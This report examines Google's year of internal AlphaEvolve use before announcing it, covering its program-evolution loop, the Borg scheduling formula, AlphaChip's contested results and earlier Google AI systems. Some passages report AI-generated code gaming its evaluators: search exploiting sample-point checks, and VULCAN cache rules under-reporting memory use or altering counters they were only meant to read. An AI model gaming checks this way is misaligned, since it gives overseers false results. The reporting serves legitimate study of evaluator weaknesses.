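# Google's Year of Internal AlphaEvolve Use Before Its Announcement

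## How AlphaEvolve works and which Google systems it was used on

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, in which large language models rewrite computer programs and automatic tests select the best versions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published on 14 May 2025, reports that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, and that this rule was "now in production for over a year". Google had therefore been using a result from AlphaEvolve to run its computers a little better for at least a year before it announced the system. It had also used other results in training Gemini, its family of language models, and in an upcoming chip.

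A self-applied gain is an improvement that an AI developer gets by using its own AI on its own chips, data centers, software or model training. The disclosure lag is the time between the first use of a system or result inside a company and the first public report of it. How much a year's lag matters depends partly on whether an AI agent was running in the data centers that year or just a few lines of ordinary code that an agent had written earlier. For the scheduling rule, it was just the code, because of how AlphaEvolve works.

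### The loop

A person has to set up the problem. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that accompanied the announcement, the user supplies a working program and puts marker comments around the blocks that the system may change. Everything outside the blocks stays fixed. The starting code must run, but it can be as crude as one-line functions that return a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, the automatic test that runs a candidate program and gives it one or more scores. Higher scores are always better, so Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the version that Google now sells, instructs users who want a faster program to submit its running time with a minus sign.

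After that the system repeats the same cycle without a person:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions, and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits in search-and-replace form: an exact stretch of the parent's code, and the new code to put in its place. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite the whole block.
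4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. If the child is promising, the database keeps it, and it can become a parent or an inspiration in a later cycle.

The version of AlphaEvolve that Novikov and colleagues describe used two Gemini models to write candidate programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many candidates, while the slower and more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better idea. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model only in December 2024, so the "early version" of AlphaEvolve that found the scheduling rule almost certainly ran on older and weaker models. The mix of fast and more capable models has continued since both 2.0 models were replaced. A sample configuration in Google Cloud's manual, which lists models from autumn 2026, still sends about nine in ten calls to a fast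 model.

Some evidence supports using a mix of cheap and expensive models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared a cheap model with one that cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. On an easy mathematical problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate solutions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than mixed runs, perhaps because a weaker model's odd suggestions add variety.

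Testing a program can take far more compute than writing it. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single candidate, but most candidates aren't promising enough to justify that. The user can therefore arrange the tests as a cascade of increasing difficulty. A small, quick test first weeds out broken code, and a program reaches each harder stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones.

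If AlphaEvolve's database always offered the highest-scoring program as the parent, the search would soon produce little except near-copies of one program. To guard against this, the database borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into the cells of a grid according to how they behave and keeps the best one found in each cell (Mouret, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, 2018). Island models keep several populations that evolve separately, so that one early success cannot take over all of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives two examples of simple traits that can count as variety among programs, the length and the complexity of the code.

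### A small example

Suppose that items arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a box that holds 10 units. It opens a new box only when no open box has room. The block open to change is one short function that chooses among the open boxes with room. The evaluator runs the program on two lists of items, with sizes 5, 7, 3, 5 and 4, 7, 2, 3, 4. It counts the boxes and returns the total with a minus sign. (The example is invented, but the counts are right, and a patient reader can check them by hand.)

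| Program | Which box gets the item | Boxes, first list | Boxes, second list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | The oldest box with room | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Generation 1, child A | The emptiest box | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Generation 1, child B | The fullest box with room | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Generation 2, child C | The fullest box with room, unless that leaves a gap of exactly 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

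In the first generation, the model receives the starting program and its score of −6, and proposes two edits. Child A doesn't improve the score, so the database may drop it, or keep it if no better program occupies its cell of the grid. Child B uses one fewer box and becomes the next parent. The second prompt contains child B, its score, and a record of where each item went, which shows a box with a gap of 1 that no later item could fill. The model adds an exception for that case, producing child C, which scores −4. No program can do better, because the items add up to 40 units.

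Child C's exception works because neither list contains an item of size 1. It might waste space on other lists, and only a test on fresh lists would show this. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in real runs. The study took the best programs that four openly available systems like AlphaEvolve had produced for a set of programming contests and re-scored them on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted, or tuned their programs to the visible tests, on at least 30% of the problems scored.

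The evaluator can also be faulty. If the one above counted boxes but never checked that every item was in a box, a program that packed nothing would get the best possible score, 0. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. For instance, when a test checked a condition only at sample points, the search could find solutions that violated it between those points.

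### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested the design by ablation, which means removing one part at a time and measuring the loss. They used two mathematical tasks: finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer steps, and packing spheres around a central sphere. On the matrix task they tried five reduced versions:

- one that always started again from the initial program instead of building on earlier children;
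- one with no background information in the prompt;
- one in which the model could not improve its own instructions;
- one that could change only a single function;
- one that used a single small model.

Only the first two reduced versions were tested on the sphere task. Every reduced version did worse than the full system when results were averaged over three runs each. This is decent evidence that the parts help, but it comes from two pure mathematics tasks and none of Google's engineering problems.

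Later work makes AlphaEvolve's search method look less special. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested a much simpler method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 on each. The method asks a model for a batch of programs, shows it a few of those that ran, chosen at random rather than by score, and asks for another batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open system, on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. It did far worse on the sphere task, fitting 438 spheres where AlphaEvolve had fitted 593. AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger, so the comparison can't show how much of that gap comes from its better search.

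Gideoni and colleagues got a larger improvement when they changed the problem's formulation instead of the search method. On one problem in analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods had moved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With a better formulation, written by people, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

Setting up AlphaEvolve can take people a long time. Google DeepMind reported that most of its mathematical experiments took hours to prepare. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scores that would steer it toward valid solutions. If the set-up matters this much, Google's advantage in using AlphaEvolve on itself probably came as much from its private simulators, usage records and test equipment as from the agent. An outsider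 with an equally good agent would have had no simulator of Google's data centers to test against.

### The Google systems

Novikov and colleagues report four uses inside Google, at different layers of the equipment on which the company trains and runs AI.

The scheduling rule is part of Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, and each machine has a limited amount of both. A bad assignment can use up a machine's memory while half its processors sit idle. Those processors are stranded resources, meaning capacity that no job can use because the machine has run out of something else. The gap of 1 in the box example is the same problem with one resource instead of two. AlphaEvolve supplied a heuristic, a short rule that gives good answers quickly without guaranteeing the best one, and Google credits it with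 recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on a kernel for matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the work of training a model like Gemini. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that performs one operation on an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. The matrices are too large for the chip's fast memory, so the kernel splits the multiplication into blocks that fit, a step known as tiling. Blocks of the wrong size leave the chip idle while data loads. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the block size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real chips.

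Those chips were Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs for training and running its own AI models. Google also used AlphaEvolve on the design of a future TPU. Engineers describe what a circuit does with each signal in a language such as Verilog, and other software then turns that description into a physical layout. Because the description is text, a language model can edit it like any other program. The edits were meant to make the circuit smaller and reduce its power use, and the edited version had to pass checks that it still computed the same thing.

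In its fourth use, AlphaEvolve directly edited the output of a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Engineers rarely edit this output by hand. The goal was to speed up attention, a central operation in modern language models, on graphics processors (GPUs).

A machine can score answers to all four problems. Novikov and colleagues call the need for automatic scoring the system's main limitation, since it rules out any task that needs experiments by hand. "We focus on problems with clear evaluators," Novikov told VentureBeat, a technology news site. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as the simplicity of a program, but the team had not optimized AlphaEvolve for this kind of grading. Much of an AI company's work can't be scored automatically, including the choice of which research question to take up next.

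### The agent and the code it finds

During a search, AlphaEvolve calls language models thousands of times and tests the code they write. The result is a piece of code that runs separately from AlphaEvolve. The scheduling rule, for example, is a function of a few lines that takes the processor and memory figures for a job and a machine and returns a number. Borg uses that number to rank machines without calling a language model.

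VentureBeat wrote that AlphaEvolve had been "quietly at work inside Google for over a year", which suggests that the agent itself was operating in the data centers all that time. Google DeepMind had described only the rule as being in production. Google's instructions to customers in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) also list optimizing the code and putting it into production as separate steps, and the customer carries out the second.

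Google must have run the agent before it could install the rule, so the internal deployment of AlphaEvolve (the use of an AI system inside the company that built it) began before the period of "over a year" given in the announcement. The rule would have kept saving capacity even if nobody had run AlphaEvolve again, so those savings don't show how often the agent ran after that. By May 2026 the agent itself was in routine use. Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), calls it a "regular tool" for designing the next TPUs. The disclosure lag should therefore be measured separately for the agent and for each piece of code it produced.

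## AlphaChip and other earlier AI work on Google's own systems

Google had been using AI on its own equipment for years before AlphaEvolve. Between 2016 and 2023 it described systems that cooled its data centers, scheduled jobs on Borg, sped up basic software routines and laid out chips. These cases give some idea of how long the company usually took to disclose such work. AlphaChip, which arranges the parts of a computer chip, is the best documented because its developers later published a dated list of the Google chips that used its layouts. They published it during a long dispute over whether AlphaChip works better than older methods.

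### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

Engineers divide a chip such as a TPU into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), first described AlphaChip. Each of their test blocks held up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are single logic gates. The position of these parts matters because long wires slow a chip down and use power, and a crowded area may leave no room for the wiring. Human experts using existing software took weeks to lay out a block.

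AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries many sequences of moves and learns from the reward that each sequence earns. It treats a block as a game that starts on an empty board:

1. Software covers the block with a grid, about 30 rows by 30 columns on average.
2. It sorts the macros from largest to smallest, so that the last ones are more likely to fit.
3. For each macro in turn, the network receives a description of the parts, their connections and the layout so far. It rates every grid cell where the macro could go, and the macro goes into the cell with the highest rating.
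4. After the last macro, a conventional method places the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull parts together and pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
5. Software scores the finished layout, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring moves more likely.

Every move except the last earns zero. For the finished layout, the preprint defines the reward as

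reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion)

on condition that density stays at or below 0.6 in every grid cell. Density is how full a cell is with parts, and the software enforces the limit by ruling out any cell where the next macro would break it.

For each group of connected parts, the software estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adding its width to its height. If three connected parts sit in columns 2, 5 and 6 and rows 3, 4 and 9, the rectangle is 5 columns wide and 7 rows high, and the estimate is 12. Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the wires would take up, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid.

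The designers ultimately want a chip that is fast, small and power-efficient, which neither quantity measures directly. A commercial design tool can measure those properties, but it needs many hours for a single layout, and training requires hundreds of thousands of layouts. The reward is therefore a proxy that is faster to compute. It does the same job as AlphaEvolve's evaluator and has the same weakness, since a layout can score well on the proxy and still make a mediocre chip.

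Google also first trains the network on other blocks, a step called pre-training. After pre-training on 20 TPU blocks, the network could lay out a new one in under a second and then improve the layout over a few hours of further training. A network without pre-training did worse after 24 hours than a pre-trained one did after 12.

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that were new to it. They compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. Annealing's layouts had on average 14.4% more wire length and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's. AlphaChip also beat RePlAce, then a leading academic program, which produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks. The preprint reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts better than or comparable to those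 of human experts.

### From the preprint to the TPUs

The preprint appeared in April 2020. Four months later Google taped out a TPU with AlphaChip layouts in it, meaning that it sent the final design to the factory. The date comes from Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics that lists the uses Google was willing to make public:

| Chip | AlphaChip layouts | Date |
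|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | August 2020 (tape-out) |
| TPU v5p | 15 | September 2021 (tape-out) |
| Trillium, the sixth TPU generation | 25 | October 2022 (tape-out) |
| Axion, a general-purpose data center processor | 7 | March 2024 (adoption) |

Google reported in June 2021 that it was using the method, when *Nature* published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). According to a summary on Mirhoseini and colleagues' laboratory page, the method had "already shaped the next generation" of Google's AI chips. The June 2021 report came ten months after the first tape-out on the list.

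The details came out much later. In September 2024 the developers published an addendum to the *Nature* paper that named the system AlphaChip. Google DeepMind's post from the same day, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, announced the release of a pre-trained network and showed how many blocks AlphaChip had laid out in each TPU generation. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported from the charts that AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2% less wire than those of Google's engineers in TPU v5e, and 6.2% less in Trillium. The v5e figures appeared four years after that chip's tape-out.

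AlphaChip therefore has at least three disclosure lags. Google published the method before its first dated use, disclosed that use ten months afterwards, and disclosed how widely it had used the method after four years. The first use may have been earlier than August 2020. Goldie and colleagues describe the three TPU generations as "additional", which suggests that an earlier one had used the method too. They also mention other hardware at Google's parent company that they could not yet disclose.

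The starting point also depends on what counts as use. According to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, an AI chip takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. They date TPU v5p to 2023, two years after its tape-out. If use begins when a chip starts running, the public knew about AlphaChip before it was in use in v5p. Similarly, Google announced AlphaEvolve's edit to a chip circuit while that chip was still in preparation.

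Google can also be slow to describe chip features designed without AI. Jouppi and colleagues mention that TPU v2, from 2017, contained SparseCore, a special unit for recommendation models that Google did not disclose until its 2023 paper on TPU v4. Some of the delay in disclosing AlphaChip's details is probably due to the normal secrecy of a chip designer.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

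The first challenge came from inside Google, where a group of employees wrote a paper arguing that simulated annealing, set up properly, beat the new method. In February 2022 an internal committee declined to let them publish it, saying the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google dismissed one of the group, Satrajit Chatterjee, the following month. He sued for wrongful dismissal and alleged scientific misconduct. Goldie and colleagues quote a court declaration according to which he told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

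Markov, a chip-design researcher, made the case publicly in *The False Dawn* (2023). He drew on the unpublished Google paper and a study from the University of California, San Diego, and concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues object that he did not disclose co-writing the Google paper, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* opened an investigation in September 2023. By the developers' account, it ended in April 2024 with the editors finding "little that actually needs correcting", and the addendum followed.

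The San Diego study matters more than the rest because other people can rerun most of it. Goldie and colleagues had several complaints about its first version:

- It skipped pre-training, which they compare to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it has seen a game of Go.
- It used 26 parallel processes to collect experience where the *Nature* paper used 512, and 8 graphics processors where the paper used 16.
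- It stopped training too early.
- Its test chips used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technology, much older than that of a current TPU.

These complaints were fair, and the San Diego group redid the work. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues first posted *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* in 2023, and a journal accepted a much-revised version in December 2025. The new version starts from the pre-trained network that Google released, collects experience with 256 processes, trains for twice as long as recommended and adds 7-nanometer designs. It also strengthens the annealing method, which now periodically copies its best layouts over its worst ones.

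One of the test designs came from Google itself, a 7-nanometer version of an open-source processor called Ariane. It is the only one of the company's test cases that is public. The results were:

| Method | Wire length (micrometers) | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 938,528 | 0.761 | 55 hours |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 958,137 | 0.772 | 38 hours |
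| Simulated annealing | 804,228 | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 952,429 | 1.219 | 2 minutes |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 745,370 | 0.946 | 1 minute |
| Human expert | 931,105 | 1.126 | Not given |

AlphaChip trains to reduce the proxy cost. Annealing achieved a slightly lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip and used 14% less wire, in a fifth of the running time and without graphics processors. The commercial program had a worse proxy cost but used the least wire, 21% less than AlphaChip.

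The program could do that because the proxy now depends little on wire length. In the 2020 preprint, wire length made up roughly five sixths of the cost on the first test block. The code Google released in 2022 adds density as a third term. With the weights Cheng and colleagues used, partly on the advice of Google engineers, wire length makes up only about an eighth of AlphaChip's cost on Ariane.

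Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the proxy predicts the quality of the finished chip. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts with a low proxy cost, put each through a full commercial design process and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for both measures of timing, which determine how fast the chip can run. Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar finding in the paper's first version by saying that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, since language models also train on a noisy signal. That's a reasonable defense of using a proxy, but it doesn't explain why annealing, using the same proxy, gets better results with less computing.

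The wider comparison covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and some version of AlphaChip did in the other three. Human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on most final measures for the larger designs. On one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and the commercial program used fewer than 3.

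Some of the results favor AlphaChip. Its total timing error was smaller than annealing's in six of the nine cases. Pre-training also let it handle an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, on which training from scratch failed, though annealing's layout of that design used 12% less wire. The San Diego group still had half as many graphics processors and collecting processes as the *Nature* paper used. They cite a 2022 paper by Google's own researchers to argue that having fewer slows training without making the layouts worse.

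None of the nine cases was a TPU block, and outsiders have no access to TPU blocks. Google's evidence on them comes from a blind internal study in May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues described in their 2024 reply. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 15 to 1 with 4 ties, and another by 13 to 4 with 3 ties. AlphaChip's developers say that standard licenses forbid them to compare commercial programs in public. Both sides could be right if a network trained on TPU blocks does well on TPU blocks but is unremarkable on other designs.

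Markov suggested another explanation for AlphaChip's use in TPUs, that Google was accepting inferior layouts to support its own research paper. This seems unlikely, because a TPU generation is a multi-billion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues recall that it took them a long time to win the chip team's trust even after their layouts were better than the human ones. Still, Google's use of 25 AlphaChip layouts in Trillium mainly shows that its engineers found them good enough. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because annealing might have done as well given as much effort.

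The disagreement remains unresolved in 2026. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no journal or conference paper in which outsiders had successfully reproduced the *Nature* results. The journal that published a later version of Markov's article has attached an expression of concern to the article while it investigates his disclosures. Google stands by the system, and its *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* still credits AlphaChip with superior layouts in recent generations. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, a study from Nanjing University and Huawei, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that reinforcement learning methods often fall short of expert quality. They blame the reward, which focuses mainly on wire length, and propose to learn a better one from finished expert layouts.

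On this evidence, it seems doubtful that AlphaChip is generally better than other methods, and the claim that it improved TPUs relies on Google's own measurements. Google has published a paper, most of the code and a trained network, but outsiders still can't determine how much AlphaChip improved the company's own TPUs.

### Data-center cooling

The oldest case is from July 2016, when Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The networks learned from past sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how a change in the settings would affect energy use, and they recommended settings to the operators. Google had been applying machine learning to the problem for two years, but DeepMind's researchers had joined only in the previous few months, so the disclosure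 lag for their system was short.

Armasu's *Google Slashes Data Center Cooling Costs By 40 Percent* also reported a 15% reduction in power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy its computers use. The ratio can't fall below 1, and Google's was already about 1.1, so the 15% must apply to the part above 1, which is the energy used for everything except computing. That reduces the data center's total energy use by one or two percent.

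In 2018 Google gave the AI more control over the cooling equipment, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Deepmind doubles down on AI-led efforts to improve datacentre energy efficiency*. The first version had only made recommendations.

### AlphaZero on Borg and AlphaDev's sorting routines

In June 2023 Google described two uses of AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning system that had mastered chess and Go. One was on Borg, the scheduler that AlphaEvolve later worked on. Engineers had written Borg's rules by hand to suit every kind of workload reasonably well. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that AlphaZero could create separate rules for different workloads, and that in "experimental trials" this cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%.

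The 19% cut applies only to underused hardware, so if a tenth of the hardware were underused, it would free 1.9% of the total. Google did not say what proportion was actually underused or when the trials took place, and it did not claim that AlphaZero was scheduling real jobs. By spring 2024, Borg had a new rule from AlphaEvolve instead.

The other use was AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero that writes very short programs one machine instruction at a time and is rewarded for making them correct and fast. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced it on 7 June in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*. Its best-known products are routines for sorting a handful of numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. Google DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% on short sequences but only about 1.7% on sequences of more than 250,000 items. AlphaDev also found a way to compute hashes,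 the short codes that programs use to look up stored data, that was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes.

AlphaDev's sorting code entered public software before Google announced the system. Marco Gelmi's *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022) added the routines to the C++ standard library of LLVM, an open-source project, after public review. In the *Nature* paper that accompanied the announcement, Mankowitz (2023) describes them as already part of that library.

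Gelmi did, however, tell reviewers in the description of the change that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. Anyone could have read this in 2022, although few people follow the change log of a C++ library. Google announced the name AlphaDev, the method and the claim of a scientific advance in June 2023. It gave no date for its first internal use of the routines.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, is AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor. It used the same basic loop but evolved only one short function at a time and needed around a million samples from the model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

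*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), the FunSearch paper, is best known for a result in pure mathematics, but it also covers bin packing, the box problem from the earlier example. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest box that has room for it. FunSearch found rules that do this only when the item fits very tightly. Otherwise, they choose a box with more space to spare, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing can fill.

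On a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more boxes than the theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The items followed a statistical distribution similar to those found in many real scheduling problems. The improvement was more modest on smaller standard tests, where the excess fell, for instance, from 5.37% to 3.11%.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues name scheduling jobs on computer clusters as one application of bin packing. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that evolved packing rules could be used in real industrial systems, but did not report using them in Google's data centers. So readers knew in December 2023 that Google could evolve packing rules with a language model, a few months before a rule of that general kind was running on Borg.

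### How long Google took

Where the dates are known, Google first reported each use between a few months and about a year and a half after it began. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, with a lag of more than a year, is toward the long end of that range. The sample is very small and includes only uses that Google chose to report. Any uses it never reported would make the true typical lag longer.

| System | First use | First report | Lag |
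|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center cooling (DeepMind's version) | A few months before the report, exact date not stated | July 2016 | A few months |
| AlphaChip: the method | August 2020 (earliest dated tape-out) | April 2020 | None, reported four months earlier |
| AlphaChip: its use in TPUs | August 2020 | June 2021 | 10 months |
| AlphaChip: number of layouts in TPU v5e | August 2020 | September 2024 | 4 years 1 month |
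| AlphaZero on Borg | Not stated (trials only) | June 2023 | Not stated |
| AlphaDev: sorting routines in LLVM | 2022 (internal use not stated) | June 2023 (AI origin noted in the 2022 code review) | 6 to 17 months |
| FunSearch: bin-packing rules | Not stated (no internal use reported) | December 2023 | Not stated |

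## The scheduling rule put into Google's data centers by spring 2024

The Borg scheduling rule is the easiest of AlphaEvolve's four uses inside Google for an outsider to examine, because Novikov and colleagues printed its code in full. The code is seven lines long, so anyone can work out by hand which machine it would pick for a given job. Google's claim that the rule saves 0.7% of the company's computing resources is much harder to check.

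### Packing with two quantities

Suppose a machine has 16 free processors and 10 GB of free memory, and Borg gives it a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB. The job fits, but leaves 14 processors and only 2 GB free. Unless Borg receives jobs that need many processors and little memory, most of those 14 processors are stranded until a job on the machine finishes.

Novikov and colleagues treated the problem as bin packing in which each item has two sizes, processors and memory, instead of the single size in the earlier box example. With any number of resources, the problem is called vector bin packing. According to *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026), the jobs always need at least as many machines as the most heavily demanded resource requires. For instance, jobs that together need 40 processors and 100 GB of memory can't fit on fewer than four machines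 with 10 processors and 50 GB each. Half the memory on those four machines stays empty however Borg arranges the jobs. A better rule can therefore recover only part of the idle capacity, and the rest depends on which machines Google buys.

Borg also has to place each job without knowing which jobs will come next or when the current ones will end. Some placements matter far more than others. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Google's cloud business, 88% of virtual machines (rented slices of a physical machine) run for less than an hour, but 98% of the resources go to the rest.

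### How Borg chooses a machine

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Borg picks a machine in two steps. Borg first finds the machines that could run the job, then scores them and picks the best. The score depends on more than how well jobs pack onto machines. For example, a machine scores higher if it already has a copy of the job's program, or if using it would help spread the job's parts across different power supplies so that one failure can't stop them all.

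Google had changed the packing part of the score several times before AlphaEvolve. Borg's first method spread jobs across all the machines. That left every machine some headroom for sudden load, but it broke the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. Best fit does the opposite, packing jobs tightly to keep some machines empty for large ones, but it works badly when users underestimate what their jobs need. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid that was designed to reduce stranded resources and packed jobs 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Google's engineers had been working on stranding for at least nine years when AlphaEvolve's rule arrived, so it isn't surprising that the remaining gain was below 1%.

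The new rule supplies only the packing part of the score. Ling and colleagues report that, for virtual machines, Borg applies its criteria in strict order, using each only to break ties left by those before it, and that packing is among the last. If Borg treats Google's own jobs the same way, it uses AlphaEvolve's rule only to choose between machines that are tied on every criterion Google ranks above packing.

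### The formula

Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, ranks first. (The published code calls the two shares "residuals", a word that usually means what is left over. The code does divide what the job needs by what is free.)

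The terms *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* measure balance. When the job would take equal shares of both resources, each term is 1 and they add up to 2. Any imbalance makes the sum larger, because

*m*/*c* + *c*/*m* − 2 = (*m* − *c*)² / (*mc*)

and a square can't be negative. If one share is twice the other, the sum is 2.5, and if it is ten times the other, the sum is 10.1. Equal shares are good because they leave the machine's mix of free resources unchanged. A machine with 4 GB for every free processor still has 4 GB for every free processor after the job arrives.

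The other two terms, *c* + *m*, are small when the job would take only a small share of a machine's free resources. Among equally balanced machines, the rule therefore picks the one with the most free resources.

The table shows the rule applied to two invented jobs and four invented machines. Job 1 needs 2 processors and 8 GB, and job 2 needs 8 processors and 5 GB.

| Machine | Free before | Score for job 1 | Left after job 1 | Score for job 2 | Left after job 2 |
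|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 processors, 16 GB | −3.0 | 2 processors, 8 GB | Can't run it | |
| B | 8 processors, 32 GB | −2.5 | 6 processors, 24 GB | −7.7 | 0 processors, 27 GB |
| C | 16 processors, 10 GB | −7.5 | 14 processors, 2 GB | −3.0 | 8 processors, 5 GB |
| D | 2 processors, 8 GB | −4.0 | Nothing | Can't run it | |

For job 1, machines A and B are both perfectly balanced, and B scores higher because it has more room. For machine C, the one from the start of this section, *c* is 2/16 = 0.125 and *m* is 8/10 = 0.8, so the score is −(0.125 + 0.8 + 6.4 + 0.156), about −7.5. Job 2 reverses the order because it needs a lot of processing and little memory, which matches what C has free. On B, it would use every processor and strand 27 GB of memory.

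Job 1 would fill machine D exactly and strand nothing, and best fit would choose it, yet D scores lower than A and B. D gets −4, the lowest score possible for a perfectly balanced machine, because the job would take everything it has left. Balance still counts for more than room overall. Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* alone exceeds 4, and the machine ranks below every balanced one, however much room it has.

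Novikov and colleagues don't explain why it helps to choose roomy machines. One likely reason is that a mismatched job unbalances them less. For example, a job might use 60% of one machine's free processors and 90% of its free memory, but only 6% and 9% on a larger machine. It would cut free memory per free processor by 75% on the first machine and by about 3% on the second. The score's balance terms are the same for both machines, since 90/60 equals 9/6, but the *c* + *m* part differs.

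The rule should have the same drawback as Borg's first method, which is that spreading jobs across machines uses up the nearly empty ones that large jobs need. Other parts of Borg may prevent this, but Novikov and colleagues give no separate results for large jobs.

### Why the rule could only rank machines

Borg filters out every machine that can't take the job before the rule runs, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

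Later experiments show what can go wrong without such a limit. *VULCAN*, a paper by Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues for an April 2027 conference, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules for a cache, a small, fast store that must delete old items to make room for new ones. When an evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's could also change the surrounding code, several of the rules it produced, including the best one, under-reported their memory use. This let the cache hold more than its official capacity, which inflated their scores. In a second test, a coding agent wrote ten rules. Four altered internal counters they were only supposed to read, and another contained a memory error that never showed up in testing.

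A strict limit can also leave little room for improvement. Dwivedula and colleagues tried letting the model's code choose only among eight items shortlisted by a standard rule. This broke nothing, but it performed almost exactly like the standard rule alone. Their own solution keeps the model's code to a simple ranking or scoring function, as Google did, but gives it many more statistics to work with.

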